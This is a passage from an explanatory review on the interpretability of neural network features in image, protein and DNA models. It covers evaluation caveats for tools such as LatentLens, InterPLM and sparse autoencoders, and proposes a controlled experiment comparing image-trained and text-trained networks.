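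The 68% figure depends on a fairly lenient test. GPT-5 counted a patch as readable if any of the five words fitted the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgements agreed substantially with people's, but some words would pass by luck. Lucky matches are more likely for *LatentLens* than for the older methods, because its words all come from descriptions of pictures. A random word from those descriptions, such as "wall", fits more photographs than a random vocabulary entry, which might be a punctuation mark. In a test on three combinations, 58% of patches still counted as readable when the researchers kept only a thousandth of the stored activations, compared with 72% when they kept them all. They conclude that a smaller collection gives less precise descriptions of equally readable patches, but the result could also mean that the test is easy to pass.

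Results also varied between the existing models, from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to about a third for two models with more than 30 billion parameters.

Patches from DINOv2 were readable about as often as patches from the networks trained on captions. But the language models wrote worse captions when connected to DINOv2. Those captions scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for CLIP and SigLIP. When a picture contained writing, the method recovered the exact words from CLIP's patches but only general words such as "screenshot" from DINOv2's.

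So a network trained only on pictures can produce representations that are easy to put into words, but putting them into words takes a connector trained on captions and a language model trained on text. The researchers didn't test whether the readable words affect the language model's answers. The result shows that the two kinds of representation fit together well, but not that any separate part of DINOv2 stands for one of these words.

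### Alphabets that people can't read

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. Protein language models learn to predict these letters much as ordinary language models predict words. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up next to each other.

Protein models seem to learn something about how proteins fold. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, reports that as many as 63% of the strongest connections in some attention heads link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review notes that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the models use the shape to make predictions. It also cites an analysis that extracted 2,309 features from a protein model called ESM-2, though such counts depend partly on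 the size of the dictionary used.

*InterPLM* (2024) also applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2. Researchers can't tell what a protein feature means by reading the sequences that activate it, but they can use databases where biologists have recorded what the parts of many proteins do, such as where they bind to other molecules. They can then check whether a feature is active on the parts with a particular annotation. Some features matched known annotations, while others responded to coherent patterns that no annotation matched.

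An unmatched feature could be noise, a product of the autoencoder or something biologists haven't recorded yet. The databases do have gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one major collection of motifs (short patterns with a particular function) had only about 350 entries as of 2025, partly because identifying a motif by experiment takes a lot of work.

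Suppose a feature is active in 50 proteins, and a database lists 40 of them as binding zinc. The feature then seems to be right 80% of the time. If experiments showed that 8 of the other 10 also bind zinc, its accuracy would be 96%, and the lower figure would have been due to missing database entries. *InterPLM* used its features to fill in missing annotations, and used a language model to describe features that matched no existing annotation. It reports both known biology and potentially new motifs. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so a new motif needs experimental confirmation.

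Experts still do much of the work of interpreting features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied which features are associated with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features corresponded to structures already known to stabilise nanobodies. Others corresponded to amino acids with no previously described role, which are now candidates for testing. The study relied heavily on manual analysis by experts to identify what the features meant.

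Research on DNA is similar. In Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, the developers reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes it was active only where there were prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After further processing, it detected prophages with an average score of 0.636, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations. The prophage label was therefore a reasonable guess, but it fit some genomes better than others.

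People can also use a feature without naming it. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* deals with software that looks for large changes in human DNA and sometimes raises false alarms. The researchers trained autoencoders on Evo 2's activity around 40,437 reported changes and measured whether each feature was more common around real changes or false alarms. They also compared these features with 15 already known to be biologically relevant. A feature that reliably signals a false alarm is useful even if nobody knows what it represents, but its usefulness doesn't explain how Evo 2 works.

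Proteins and DNA are evidence against a simple version of the tractability claim, that discrete tokens make a network readable. Both have discrete tokens, yet researchers need databases, experts and experiments to interpret models trained on them. Nearly everyone already knows what the tokens in text mean, which makes a language model's features easier to name. This supports the weaker version of the claim, but it doesn't mean the network itself is any simpler.

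People may learn new things from networks trained on data they can't read, as with AlphaZero's chess concepts. Because proteins are physical objects, researchers can test by experiment whether a feature in a protein model corresponds to something real. There is often no comparable test for a feature in a language model that seems to represent sarcasm.

### What a fair comparison would require

Chiaburu and colleagues compare their best score for a standard autoencoder on images, about 0.35, with scores from other papers that used similar tests, about 0.15 for text and 0.66 for proteins. Text has the lowest score, but the studies differ in too many ways to conclude that it is the hardest of the three to interpret.

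- The text score comes from Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. Larger models may have clearer features, or more tangled ones.
- Different models wrote and tested the descriptions. In Chiaburu and colleagues' own experiment, replacing a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters with one of 12 billion raised the score from 0.20 to 0.35.
- Language models do the labelling, and they know text best. Pictures had to pass through captions, so a low score could mean that a feature is obscure or that LLaVA left out what mattered.
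- Researchers have spent much more effort on text. *LatentLens* roughly doubled the share of readable patches without changing the networks, so earlier figures for images partly measured the tools.

The scores also depend on which features the researchers choose. Each of the three studies tested between 100 and 200 features, a small part of a dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues found that none of the common measures of an autoencoder's quality, including how well it reconstructs activations, was strongly related to how well a language model could describe its features. They checked their own score against people's, but with only 16 participants and two features.

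In a controlled experiment, a program could generate simple scenes, so that researchers know every fact about them, and turn each scene into a picture and a written description containing the same facts. Researchers would train one network on the pictures and another of the same design and size on the descriptions, until both answered questions about the scenes equally well. They would then apply the same kind of autoencoder to both networks, check that it reconstructed their activations equally well, and measure how many of the known facts had a feature of their own. Repeating this with random networks would show how much of the result comes from the data and the method.

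Another version of the experiment would distinguish the weaker and stronger forms of the tractability claim. The researchers could replace every token in the descriptions with an arbitrary code number, so that "red" was always 4,071. The network would be unaffected, because it already receives tokens as numbers, but people could no longer read its inputs and outputs. If features were easy to name only when the words were visible, text's advantage would come from what the reader already knows. If the text network's features still matched the known facts better than the picture network's did, that would be evidence for the stronger claim that networks trained on text are easier to explain correctly.

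None of these studies is an experiment of this kind. Chiaburu and colleagues ran their own tests only on image networks and took the other scores from earlier work. *LatentLens* changes the image network while keeping the language models and training captions the same. This allows a comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP, but not of a network trained on pictures with one trained on text.
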